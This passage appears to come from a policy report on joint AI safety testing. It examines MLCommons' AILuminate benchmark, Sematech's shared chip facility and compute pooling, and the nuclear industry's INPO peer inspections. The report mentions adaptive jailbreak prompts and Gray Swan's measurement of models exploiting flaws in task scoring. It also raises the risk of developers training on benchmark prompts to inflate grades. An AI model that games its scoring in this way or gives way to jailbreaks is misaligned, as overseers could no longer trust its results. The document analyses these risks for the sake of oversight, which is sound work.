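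Musk's plan would address the pilot's greatest weakness, because a competitor could raise the alarm in time to stop a release. It would also take a lot of work. If eight companies each tested the other seven, every round would require 56 tests, and a ninth company would raise that to 72. Anthropic thought that even one exchange with OpenAI took substantial organising.

The plan would also expose each company's unreleased model to seven or eight competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already suspect Chinese developers of copying their released models, so they would be reluctant to let those developers test a new model before launch. A tested company could limit this exposure by running its competitors' tests on its own computers. But it would then see the questions and could train its next model to pass them, so the competitors would need to write new tests for every round.

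## MLCommons and its shared safety benchmark

Rival developers would not have to test each other's models if an outside body ran one common test on all of them. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and academics, runs such a test. It builds benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. It grew out of MLPerf, a group that began in 2018 to measure how fast computers can train and run AI models. In December 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, which grades chatbots on how often they give harmful answers.

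### Members, votes and dues

MLCommons has the same tax status as the Frontier Model Forum but a much broader membership of more than 125. Its *Get Involved* page lists dues of $90,000 a year for companies with 500 or more employees, plus a joining fee of the same amount. Smaller companies pay $18,000. Academics pay nothing and can vote. Non-profits and government bodies with ten or more staff join as observers without a vote but generally pay the same as companies of their size, so a consumer group with 20 staff would pay $18,000 a year.

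Voting members can chair working groups and stand in elections, according to MLCommons' *Join Our Community*. MLCommons depends little on any single member's dues. If 40 large companies paid the full rate, one departure would cut that income by 2.5 per cent, a much smaller share than the Forum would lose. Some companies also sponsored AILuminate directly, so the safety work may depend more on a few firms than the dues income does.

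MLCommons' *Leadership* page listed ten directors in December 2025. Eight worked for companies, one was a Harvard professor and one ran MLPerf for MLCommons itself. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the board as balancing academia, small companies and large ones, but with only one academic, the balance is mostly between companies. Most of these companies sell chips or computing services, and only two of them, Google and Meta, had systems in the first set of grades. MLCommons' president, Peter Mattson, works for Google and co-chairs the benchmark with two academics.

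The working group that built AILuminate is open to anyone, including non-members. It divided the work into eight streams with volunteer leaders and made design decisions by consensus. Consensus stops large firms from outvoting everyone else, but it also lets a developer's employees delay a proposal they dislike. Developers can pay staff to attend meetings, which gives them an advantage over volunteers with other jobs.

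### The hazards

AILuminate covers 12 kinds of harmful answer, including help with violent crimes, self-harm or weapons of mass destruction, as well as hate, defamation and breaches of privacy. A written standard defines which answers count as violations. For example, a chatbot may describe a violent crime but not encourage or enable one.

Developers could tilt the results by keeping hazards that their models handle badly off the list. The open working group makes this harder, because outsiders can object, but Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the process had no public comment period. Some rules are lenient. For example, medical advice passes if it comes with a suitable disclaimer, even if it is inaccurate. The test also leaves out bias, long conversations and expert attackers.

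Leaving out expert attackers makes a big difference. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the French company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model under attack and raised their effectiveness from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (AIwire, 2024) quotes Mattson as saying that the benchmark concerns product safety, which he called "near-term, practical, business value oriented." The benchmark does not test whether an AI agent could carry out a large cyberattack, one of the dangers that developers' own frameworks address. Single answers are much easier to grade than long conversations or an agent's actions, so this narrow scope doesn't show that developers protected themselves.

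### The prompts

Three outside suppliers each wrote about a third of the prompts. MLCommons has 12,000 practice prompts for developers to prepare with and 12,000 official prompts that it keeps secret. Each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who adds a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

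A developer could cheat by training its model on the prompts, which would improve its grade without making the model much safer in general. MLCommons draws the practice and official prompts at random from the same pool, so a model that does much better on the practice prompts will look suspicious. It also holds prompts in reserve, and its contracts forbid suppliers from licensing the same prompts to anyone else.

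The official prompts are secret, but when MLCommons tests a model that runs on its developer's own computers, it has to send the prompts there, and the developer could record them. MLCommons asks developers not to record the prompts or train on them. At the launch its licence forbade training on the sample prompts, but it had not adopted signed agreements with developers to the same effect. Ghosh and colleagues disclose this in a list of about 50 ways the benchmark could fail, which also shows the remedies MLCommons had and hadn't adopted. The list is a candid self-assessment rather than an audit, because two of the benchmark's own authors vouched for its answers.

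### The automated judge

MLCommons combines the results of several AI models to decide whether each answer violates the standard, because a single model might favour systems from its own developer. It trained some of these models on answers that people had labelled, with three people voting on each answer.

MLCommons keeps the judge's exact make-up secret because a developer with a copy could use it to filter out every answer that would lower its score. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether any developer's models help to judge its own products. The designers considered safety models from Google and Meta. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* cites the open process, the outside prompt suppliers and the directors' legal duties as protections against conflicts of interest. It also says there is "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat' the benchmark", which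 is hard to reconcile with how carefully MLCommons guards the prompts and the judge.

The judge also makes errors. MLCommons designed it to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. Ghosh and colleagues think these errors are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and warn that a system's margin of error can span more than one grade.

### The grades and the reference models

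MLCommons calculates the percentage of a system's answers that violate the standard and, for every grade except the highest, divides it by the percentage for a reference:

Relative ratio = system's violation rate / reference's violation rate

The table assumes that the reference breaks the standard in 240 of 12,000 answers, or 2 per cent.

| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
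| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1 per cent or less | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | Ratio of at least 1.5 but under 3 | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 720 or more |

MLCommons bases the reference on small models that anyone can download, with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It uses the worse score of the two best performers, so at least two small models are certain to get a Good or better.

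This choice made the first grades more generous. Google's small model Gemma 2 9b was graded Very Good, so it had at most half as many violations as the reference. The reference score must therefore have come from the second-best small model. If MLCommons had used Gemma's score, the second-best model would have had at least twice as many violations as the reference and dropped from Good to Fair or Poor.

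Developers also had some influence over which models could become the reference, because MLCommons worked with each of them to choose a leading model and a smaller or cheaper one for the launch. A developer could have made its large model look better by entering a weak small one. But this would fail if two other small models did well, so several firms would probably have to do it to lower the standard much.

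### Consent and publication

MLCommons only sends prompts and reads the answers, so it does not need a developer's code and can test many systems as an ordinary customer would. This makes it less dependent on developers than a body that tests unreleased models. A developer could still cut off MLCommons's access, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's general access to Claude.

For the launch, MLCommons selected Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the developers of greatest public interest. It let sponsors choose whether to include their systems, so a sponsor outside that group could apparently avoid an embarrassing grade by declining. In 2025 MLCommons announced a new policy on which systems it would test, meant to balance giving developers notice and a practice test against keeping the results current. The announcement doesn't mention a right to refuse, so MLCommons seems to have kept the choice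 for itself.

A developer can also estimate its grade in advance. The online practice test uses the same secret judge as the official one, and MLCommons describes its results as a very close approximation of the official results. If the grade looks poor, the developer can improve the model before taking the official test. Afterward, it receives a report on its grades but can't see which answers failed. It can question a grade by email, though it is unclear whether any developer has done so.

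MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid publishing any result, including practice results, except an official one that MLCommons has already published. This prevents a developer from advertising a flattering practice score, but it also bars an academic from publishing a new chatbot's poor score on the practice test.

MLCommons requires the advertised version of a system to have the same safeguards as the tested version. If a developer breaks its rules, MLCommons can publicly correct misleading claims, restrict the use of its trademarks or permanently ban a system from the benchmark. A ban would hurt a developer with a good grade, but one with a poor grade might be glad to leave. Banning a leading developer would also make the benchmark much less valuable to MLCommons.

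### The first results

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives the English grades for 15 systems, all now out of date:

| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8b, Phi 3.5 Mini, and Ministral 8B and Mistral Large with output moderation |
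| Fair | Ministral 8B and Mistral Large without that moderation |
| Poor | OLMo 7b |

Two models from the French developer Mistral each appear twice, with and without a filter that checks answers before the user sees them. The filter raised both models' grades from Fair to Good. A developer can therefore influence its grade through the set-up it recommends, and a business that leaves out the filter shouldn't rely on the higher grade.

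The grades show no obvious favouritism towards firms on the board. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than both Claude models, although Anthropic has no director and MLCommons' president works for Google. But no system from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI scored below Good, so MLCommons didn't have to publish a seriously damaging grade for any of them. The only Poor went to a non-profit's older model, OLMo, which MLCommons had included to show how difficult the test was.

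By June 2026 MLCommons had also produced a draft benchmark for jailbreaks. It tests only models that anyone can download, and the report does not name them. MLCommons withholds model names for all benchmarks still in development. This is reasonable while the method may be faulty, but it means that the harder test puts no named developer under pressure.

Gray Swan, a security company that also tests models privately for AI developers, has been less cautious. In December 2026 it launched a public tracker that names current models (Gray Swan, 2026). One test measured how often models exploited flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has full editorial control, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with its private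 clients.

### Peer review in MLPerf

Companies submit their own results to MLPerf, MLCommons' older speed benchmark, and inspect each other's entries before publication. A chip maker that might lose sales to a competitor's inflated result can check that entry for forbidden shortcuts. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes the tests as peer-reviewed and reproducible.

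Rivals also have little reason to agree on loose rules for a speed test, because a rule that raised every entrant's reported speed by 20 per cent would leave the ranking unchanged. But an easy safety test could benefit all of them, since customers and governments may care more about whether chatbots are safe enough than about which is safest.

AILuminate's relative grades partly remove this temptation. Suppose a system has 300 violations and the reference has 240, a ratio of 1.25, which earns a Good. If MLCommons dropped some hard prompts and both totals halved, the ratio would still be 1.25. An easier test would raise the grade only if it helped the system more than the reference, or brought the system's violations below the fixed limit for Excellent. But relative grades do little to penalize a fault that every system shares, including the reference models.

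MLPerf's peer review would also be hard to copy for safety tests. To inspect a rival's result properly, a developer would need to see the official prompts and the failed answers, and could then train its own model on them. Neutral staff could check a sample instead, but they would lack a competitor's motive to find mistakes. MLCommons could also ask each developer to propose prompts that it expects its rivals to fail, which would make use of that motive without showing developers the rest of the test.

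### MLCommons' power over safety decisions

Of the five safety decisions, MLCommons has the most control over what to test and what counts as passing. Its working group chooses the hazards and sets the thresholds, although developers' employees take part. It mostly relies on the access that customers already have. It decides which official results to publish, subject to its own limits on naming models in draft tests.

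MLCommons has no power to delay or stop a model. Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to help people decide whether to release, buy or permit a system, but AILuminate grades systems that are already public. A developer can use the practice test before launch and still release a model that does badly. The grade would put more pressure on developers if large customers refused to buy any chatbot rated below Good.

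## Shared facilities: Sematech, and compute for AI safety work

MLCommons tests most AI models through access that any customer can buy, so it needs little equipment of its own. A body that ran longer or more dangerous tests would need many computers, and some of the companies that own the most computers are developers whose models it would test.

Rival companies have paid for an expensive shared facility before. In 1987, American chip makers set up Sematech, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", a research centre with an experimental factory in Austin, Texas, to catch up with Japanese manufacturers. The project had nothing to do with safety, but its members competed directly with each other and gave it far more money than AI developers have given the Frontier Model Forum.

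### Money, staff and votes

The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, listed 14 Sematech members in *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989): Advanced Micro Devices, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron Technology, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Each committed to four years of full funding and had to give two years' notice before leaving.

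Sematech members paid 1 per cent of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). A firm with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2 per cent, while one with sales of $3 billion paid half a per cent. The minimum discouraged small firms from joining. The maximum limited how much Sematech depended on any one large firm, since $15 million was about 7.5 per cent of its annual budget of about $200 million.

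The Department of Defense matched the members' money, up to $100 million a year, because officials worried that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. Although the department supplied half the budget, Congress wanted industry to lead and limited the department's ability to change the research programme, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). DARPA, the department's research agency, sat on the board without a vote, alongside representatives of each member and of suppliers of chip-making machines and materials.

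Although DARPA had no vote in Sematech, it could set conditions before it paid anything because Sematech needed its signature. DARPA signed an agreement in May 1988 only after Sematech had promised to set clearer goals and to commit 20 per cent of its budget to projects involving outside organisations.

Congress also created an advisory council of seven business leaders and five officials to guide Sematech. Almost two years later the council had yet to meet, because the defence secretary hadn't sent the president any names for the seven business seats. GAO thought Sematech lacked the direction and oversight Congress had expected. A Commerce Department official still wrote a report that came out in the council's name in May 1989. Sematech carried on without the council, as the Frontier Model Forum did without the advisory board it had promised.

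Members lent Sematech about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for between six months and two and a half years. Members that paid more could generally send more people. Sematech promised not to hire any of these staff permanently without their employer's consent, which encouraged members to send good engineers. But as a result, most of the technical staff expected to return to a member firm that would decide their next promotion, which gave them a reason to avoid displeasing it.

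### Why the factory lost its purpose

Under its first research plan, Sematech would have spent more than 80 per cent of its budget internally, on building and using the factory. Engineers from rival firms would have perfected new manufacturing methods there and taken them back to their companies.

Sematech had some success in sharing knowledge with its members. In November 1988, more than 200 people from member companies attended a workshop on how Sematech had designed and built its factory, and six members planned to copy the technology in their own plants. Manufacturing methods were harder to share because they were a large part of what the members competed on. Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps, and a firm that performs them better gets more working chips from each silicon wafer, so each chip costs less.

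*The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) reports that in its second year Sematech moved away from joint work on members' manufacturing methods and towards projects with the companies that supplied their equipment. According to the paper, this was mainly because members didn't want to show each other methods that were critical to their success in the market.

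The Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991) describes some signs of this reluctance. Members spent far more developing their own methods than Sematech did, and would not commit their best engineers to the joint effort. Sematech also couldn't easily imitate high-volume production without making real commercial products, which its charter prohibited.

GAO explains the change differently. An internal study had found that members planned to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which threatened those suppliers' survival. Sematech therefore gave the suppliers priority.

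Both explanations are probably right. The suppliers' decline gave Sematech a good reason to help them, and the members' secrecy made the original work easier to give up. If members had been sharing their best methods in Austin, they would presumably have fought harder to keep the factory at the centre of the programme.

Sematech quickly shifted its spending toward projects with equipment makers. Irwin and Klenow, citing a 1992 trade magazine article, put this spending at under $30 million in 1989 and about $130 million two years later, out of a budget of $233 million. GAO gives a somewhat lower figure for outside research in 1991, 48 per cent of the budget, and the Los Angeles Times gives a higher one, more than 60 per cent. By 1992 Sematech was using only about 60 per cent of its factory's capacity. Bill George, its chief operating officer, told the newspaper that he had kept a notebook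 page headed "Reasons we should have a fab" (a chip factory).

Rivalry had already changed what Sematech's members worked on together. Then the suppliers, who competed with each other, began to worry about secrecy too. They feared that their designs would leak if everyone worked in the same building, so Sematech moved most of its equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites and generally let them own the resulting inventions.

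Other consortia seem to behave similarly. In *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, Majewski (2004) examined contracts for American research consortia and found that members were more likely to outsource their joint research when they were direct competitors. She concludes that many consortia organise themselves to avoid passing knowledge between members.

The members' fears may have been exaggerated. Several companies told GAO that one of Sematech's most important contributions was giving them a place to discuss manufacturing problems. They often discovered that they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar faults. AI developers might find the same if they compared their methods for testing models, but a firm has to reveal a secret to find out whether its rivals already know it.

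### Free to judge suppliers

Sematech could act fairly freely on equipment because its members bought machines and didn't sell them to each other. A more reliable machine helped every member. A finding that a machine was bad hurt its supplier but helped the members. The consortium developed common methods for evaluating equipment, and its members agreed on guidelines for working with suppliers.

Robert Graham, who ran the equipment maker Novellus Systems, complained to the Los Angeles Times that Sematech acted as a kingmaker by picking one company, usually the biggest, for each technology. Graham was not neutral, since Novellus had no Sematech contracts, but his complaint is still evidence that Sematech's choices mattered to suppliers. Suppliers depended on Sematech for money and on its members for sales, yet they shared a single vote on its board.

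Early on, members also used this power to keep benefits from other chip makers. A supplier that developed a machine with Sematech's help couldn't sell it to non-members for a year. Sematech suspended the rule in late 1991 after heavy criticism, but members could still get new equipment six to nine months before anyone else. A similar rule in a safety consortium would be hard to defend, because a better test for dangerous behaviour helps the public most if every developer uses it.

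A later project came closer to joint testing. In the mid-1990s the industry was preparing to move to larger wafers, 300 millimetres across. The change was likely to cost more than $10 billion, too much for any one company to lead. Sematech set up a subsidiary, the International 300mm Initiative, in which 13 chip makers from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan jointly evaluated suppliers' new machines. They and a parallel Japanese group also agreed to accept only two systems for carrying wafers around a factory, down from ten in the previous generation.

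The 300mm Initiative was a testing body run by fierce competitors, and it could set standards that the tested firms had to meet. Its members were not the firms being tested, but they still kept it small. Early plans allowed for a budget of up to $100 million a year, but prospective members chose an 18-month project costing $26 million, about $2 million each.

An AI consortium would have the same freedom to judge companies that sell to developers, but it would not be free to judge a member's own model. It could, for example, require outside testing firms to cut test environments off from the internet. After the incidents at Irregular, every developer that had hired the company had reason to want such a rule.

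### Members that left

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving Sematech, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that Sematech was giving cash to equipment companies instead of developing methods for making more advanced chips, its original purpose.

Sematech had therefore made a decision that some members opposed, and the decision stood. But this is weak evidence that Sematech's staff could act against its members' wishes, because most members seem to have wanted the change.

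Irwin and Klenow suggest that Sematech's research may have been least useful to the firms that left. Intel, which stayed, believed it had saved between $200 million and $300 million through better production, at a cost of about $17 million a year. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, attribute the departures to "a variety of reasons", so the firms' public complaints may not fully explain why they left.

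The notice period protected Sematech's budget, but it also gave a large member time to bargain. In 1998 Motorola gave notice that it would withdraw in two years unless Sematech moved its research priorities closer to Motorola's interests, Tech Monitor reported. Motorola was then contributing $20 million a year and had 20 staff on site. It lost nothing immediately by giving notice, since it kept its membership and board seat while the other members decided how much to concede. A safety consortium could reduce this risk by taking away a member's vote on research priorities once it gives notice.

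Sematech also lost its largest funder. According to Tech Monitor, DARPA decided to divide its money for chip-making research among Sematech, individual companies and universities because it thought the industry could now pay for the consortium itself. Federal funding ended in 1996 by mutual agreement. The members kept Sematech going and paid in more than before, which is good evidence that they found it worth the money. By then, Sematech worked mostly on problems its members were happy to share.

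### What members did with their own research

Irwin and Klenow tried to measure whether Sematech added to its members' research or replaced some of it. They collected financial accounts for 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of the 14 founders. They compared how research spending as a share of sales changed after the founders joined with how it changed at firms that stayed out. They controlled for lasting differences between firms, industry-wide changes from year to year, each firm's age and its spending the year before.

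Sematech membership was associated with a fall of 1 to 1.8 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales. The six members had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a fall of 1.4 points, near the middle of that range, amounts to about $300 million less research spending a year.

The fall need not mean that members learned less. In Irwin and Klenow's model, a firm can use its own research and part of what Sematech does:

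Useful research = own research + (1 + λ) × θ × all members' dues

Here λ is the government's contribution for each dollar of dues, and θ is how much of a firm's own research a dollar of Sematech's work can replace. If 14 identical firms each pay 1 per cent of sales and the government matches them (λ = 1), Sematech's work replaces research worth 28θ per cent of each firm's sales. After subtracting the dues, the firm's total spending falls by 28θ − 1 per cent of sales. A fall of 1.4 points implies that θ is about 0.09, so each dollar Sematech spent saved each member about 9 cents. The 14 members together saved about $1.20 for each dollar, half of which the government had paid.

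Irwin and Klenow conclude that Sematech mainly stopped members from duplicating each other's work. They also surveyed all 14 founding members, but only five answered. Three of those reported no effect on their total research spending, and two reported a fall.

Flamm and Wang accepted the general approach but found serious faults in how Irwin and Klenow carried it out. Using the same data, Flamm and Wang couldn't reproduce many of the published figures. One estimate, published as a fall of about one point, was close to zero when they recalculated it. Another, which gave larger firms more weight, still showed a fall of 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 firms didn't make semiconductors at all. When Flamm and Wang added more firms and extended the data to 1998, most of the estimates that gave larger firms more weight still showed a fall, but many had very wide margins of error. Members probably cut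 their own research somewhat, but the figure of $300 million deserves little confidence.

Flamm and Wang also dispute that a fall in research spending would prove that firms had avoided duplicate work. Spending could fall through coordination too, because firms that choose their research jointly may do less of it if little of the benefit reaches the others, as in the spillover model of research between competitors.

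Duplication is often useful in safety testing because one team may find a fault that another misses, such as an AI model's ability to deceive its users. In chip research, by contrast, a company wastes money if it independently discovers a way to etch a wafer that another has already found. If a joint tester led its members to shrink their own safety teams, it might save money but miss more faults. Members could guard against this by promising to maintain their own testing, though Sematech placed no restriction on what members spent outside it.

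### Compute as a shared facility

An AI consortium's equivalent of Sematech's factory would be a large number of chips in a data centre. Felstead thinks that sharing compute would allow faster and more intensive safety tests, support smaller developers and keep safety work from being neglected when resources are short. He cites the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic as an example of joint testing, but none of rival developers pooling compute.

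Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor MLCommons provides a pool of compute that competing frontier developers pay for and a joint tester controls. On this evidence, such a pool is still only a proposal.

Three other arrangements resemble such a pool but differ in who controls them. One is donated compute. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and the US National AI Research Resource pilot were both designed to give outside researchers computing time, with help from companies. Having a public body choose the projects can protect researchers from a donor's displeasure, because a donor that dislikes one project would have to withdraw from the whole programme.

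Developers also rent compute from their rivals. Anthropic runs some of its work on Google's chips. This shows that competitors can trust each other with valuable computing work when a contract covers it and the owner of the chips is paid, but the deal gives neither company a say over the other's safety decisions. A joint tester could rent chips in the same way, but would be wise not to rent them from the firm whose model it was testing.

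The most ambitious idea is a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva. CERN's members are states, which don't compete commercially in particle physics. An AI laboratory owned by governments might work similarly, but one owned by AI developers would be more like Sematech, and its members would have the same reasons as Sematech's to keep their best methods and engineers in-house.

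### A grant that runs out during a test

Compute is harder to hand over than money because nobody can save it. A tester that starts late can keep its cash in the bank, but it loses any computing time it doesn't use in the meantime.

Suppose a tester needs 1,000 chips for 30 days to examine a model that the developer will release on day 35. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the computing costs about $2.2 million. A company could give the tester that amount or lend it the chips from day 0 to day 30.

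| What happens | Days of testing before release |
|---|---|
| Chips on loan, and everything goes to plan | 30 |
| Chips on loan, but the model arrives ten days late | 20 |
| Cash, but the model arrives ten days late | 25 |
| The lender recalls the chips on day 10, with seven days' notice | 17 |
| The same recall, but the tester rents other chips and needs ten days to move | 25 |

When the model arrives late, the tester with borrowed chips loses a third of its testing time, even though the lender has kept its promise. The tester with cash can rent chips from day 10 until the release, if any are available. A recall of the borrowed chips does more damage, and the lender may have an innocent reason for it, such as a sudden rise in demand from its own customers. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a recall from one made because the lender had heard the tests were going badly for it.

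A loan agreement could fix most of this by starting the 30 days when the model arrives and preventing the lender from recalling the chips once a test has begun. Sematech's terms were stronger because members had to give two years' notice before leaving, which is many times longer than any test in this example.

The tester could also lease its own chips. At the same assumed price, 1,000 chips would cost about $26 million a year, or about $4.4 million for each of six members. The total is nearly nine times the Forum's latest annual income, but large technology companies could afford it. Sematech's members together paid around $100 million a year in the late 1980s. However, the chips might stand idle between major releases, as part of Sematech's factory did, and members would be tempted to cut the budget.

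A tester with plenty of chips would still need a copy of the unreleased model to run on them. The developer would be sending its most valuable secret to a building that its rivals help pay for, and where their engineers might work. Judging by how Sematech's suppliers behaved, the developer would insist that the tests take place on its own premises. The tester would then depend on the developer for the computers as well as the model.

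The tester could still use its own chips for work that exposes nobody's secrets, such as developing new tests and trying them on models that anyone can download. The tests would then be ready when a developer gave it access.

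## The nuclear operators' institute: peer inspection with sanctions

Every company that runs a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States lets engineers from other power companies inspect the plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body, organises the inspections. The utilities founded it in 1979 and still fund and govern it. INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that INPO has several times pressed an owner to shut down a reactor, delay a start-up or change its management.

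### Why utilities accepted inspection

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and President Carter appointed a commission to investigate. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains that the commission's work helped persuade the utilities to create the institute. Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told the heads of other utilities that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Rees took up the phrase in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

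McCarthy argued that one plant's accident could close every plant. Taylor and Wolak think the danger is real because a country can give up nuclear power and get its electricity from other sources. Germany did so after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Governments are much less likely to close all the banks after a financial crisis, so banks have had less reason to restrain each other.

But a shared danger doesn't make every company careful. Suppose there are 27 utilities, as many as INPO had members in 2007, and an accident at any of them would cost each one $5 billion by shutting down its nuclear plants. One utility could spend $20 million a year to cut the yearly chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. This would save that utility only $5 million a year on average, so it would lose money, but it would save all 27 together $135 million. The other 26 therefore have good reason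 to make the utility spend the money, and to accept inspections themselves if that is necessary.

INPO's founders considered a board of outsiders but dropped the idea because the industry might not have accepted its authority. In 2007 the board had 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. INPO also had an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the industry, like the one the Frontier Model Forum promised. INPO's budget was $81.6 million, mostly from dues based on how many plants and reactors each member had. The average member therefore paid about $3 million, as much as the Forum's entire income in its latest published year.

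INPO has about 300 staff of its own and 60 on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). The people on loan expect to return to a member company, as did the engineers whom chip makers lent to Sematech. But they made up only about a third of INPO's technical staff in 2007, compared with more than half at Sematech.

### How an inspection works

INPO inspects each plant about every two years with a team of 15 to 20 people. The team includes INPO staff, reactor operators and other specialists from different utilities, someone from the host company, and a senior industry executive as adviser. It starts by studying the plant's operating data.

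At the plant, the team examines maintenance, engineering, radiation protection and other areas. It watches control room crews handle simulator exercises and, where possible, observes the plant starting up or shutting down. It compares what it sees with written objectives that often go beyond the law. INPO writes these objectives with help from the industry, but doesn't relax them for a member that finds one hard to meet, for example because of a labour agreement.

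When INPO tried out a new procedure at the Prairie Island plant, the inspection took three weeks, according to the Utilities Service Alliance (2019). The full team spent the first week at the plant and the second in Atlanta, where it reviewed the material and began its report. A smaller team then went back to check the findings.

At a closing meeting, the team tells the utility's chief executive what it found, including impressions too subjective to put in writing. INPO also rates the plant. In 2007 the scale ran from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin), and no plant had received a 5 for over a decade. A union branch, IBEW Local 97 (2021), later described the scale as running from 1 to 4, so it seems to have changed. The final report includes the corrections the utility has promised to make, and later inspectors check whether they worked.

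INPO at first sent these reports to the whole industry. Rees, quoted by Taylor and Wolak, read dozens of them and thought the language was so tactful that INPO's officials were "pulling their punches". Chief executives were nervous about what a blunt report might do to them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, INPO's chief executive, said the discussions became more candid. A safety tester that must circulate every report may face the same pressure to soften its findings.

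Members learn each other's ratings. At a yearly meeting of chief executives, INPO's president showed slides that listed the utilities by name, from best to worst. One executive told Rees that those at the bottom felt "rather uneasy to say the least", and called the method "management by embarrassment". Competitors can learn from a low rating that a plant is badly run, but not how the plant works. The public sees neither the ratings nor the reports.

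### What INPO can do to a member

INPO's board has approved a procedure for members that ignore its findings. INPO's chief executive first takes the matter up with the member's chief executive, then, if necessary, with the member's board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which it had never done as of 2007.

A utility suspended from INPO would have trouble getting insurance, which would make it harder to keep operating. Many utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company, and have authorised INPO to show it their inspection reports, which it checks for anything that might make a plant uninsurable. A utility therefore can't easily threaten to leave INPO, whereas a developer that left the Frontier Model Forum would apparently lose little except access to the Forum's work.

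The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can fine a utility or order it to close a plant. INPO keeps its findings about individual plants private, but encourages utilities to let the NRC read them at the plant. If INPO learns of a legally reportable defect, it must make sure the NRC knows about it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

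### Peach Bottom

An early INPO inspection of the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania found managers unwilling to enforce proper standards, and another a year later again found serious problems. In December 1985 INPO counted 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Some operators had been reading unauthorised material.

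The following month, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman, John Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". He predicted that the staff's performance would not improve without a personal acknowledgement from Everett. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors and wrote to the chairman about the staff's complacency.

Neither warning was enough. The fine was small for a large utility, and Peach Bottom went on producing electricity. INPO was also complaining about the company's leaders to those same leaders, who could disappoint their peers at the yearly meeting and still keep their jobs as long as their board did not intervene.

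On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a report that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down one reactor within 36 hours (*Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). The other reactor was already shut down for refuelling. The NRC's later *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blamed plant and corporate managers for failing to identify and correct the problem. INPO had made much the same criticism to the company's chairman 14 months before the shutdown.

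INPO then formed an industry panel, which harshly criticised the company's senior managers. According to Three Mile Island Alert, Pate called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company's board pushed the top managers into early retirement, and their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

The NRC fined Philadelphia Electric $1.25 million in August 1988, the largest fine in the agency's history, and let the plant restart the next year. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Almost all of this went on changes to the plant and replacement electricity, and the fine came to half a per cent of the total.

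Peach Bottom is good evidence of actual autonomy, because INPO won changes that the company's senior managers had resisted for years. But Taylor and Wolak leave out the NRC's shutdown order, which makes INPO look more powerful than it was. The plant was earning nothing when INPO's panel criticised the managers. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the NRC's chairman had told the company in September 1987 that the plant wouldn't reopen soon. The directors would have found it expensive to keep managers whom both the regulator and the rest of the industry had condemned.

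### Responsible Care, a programme without sanctions

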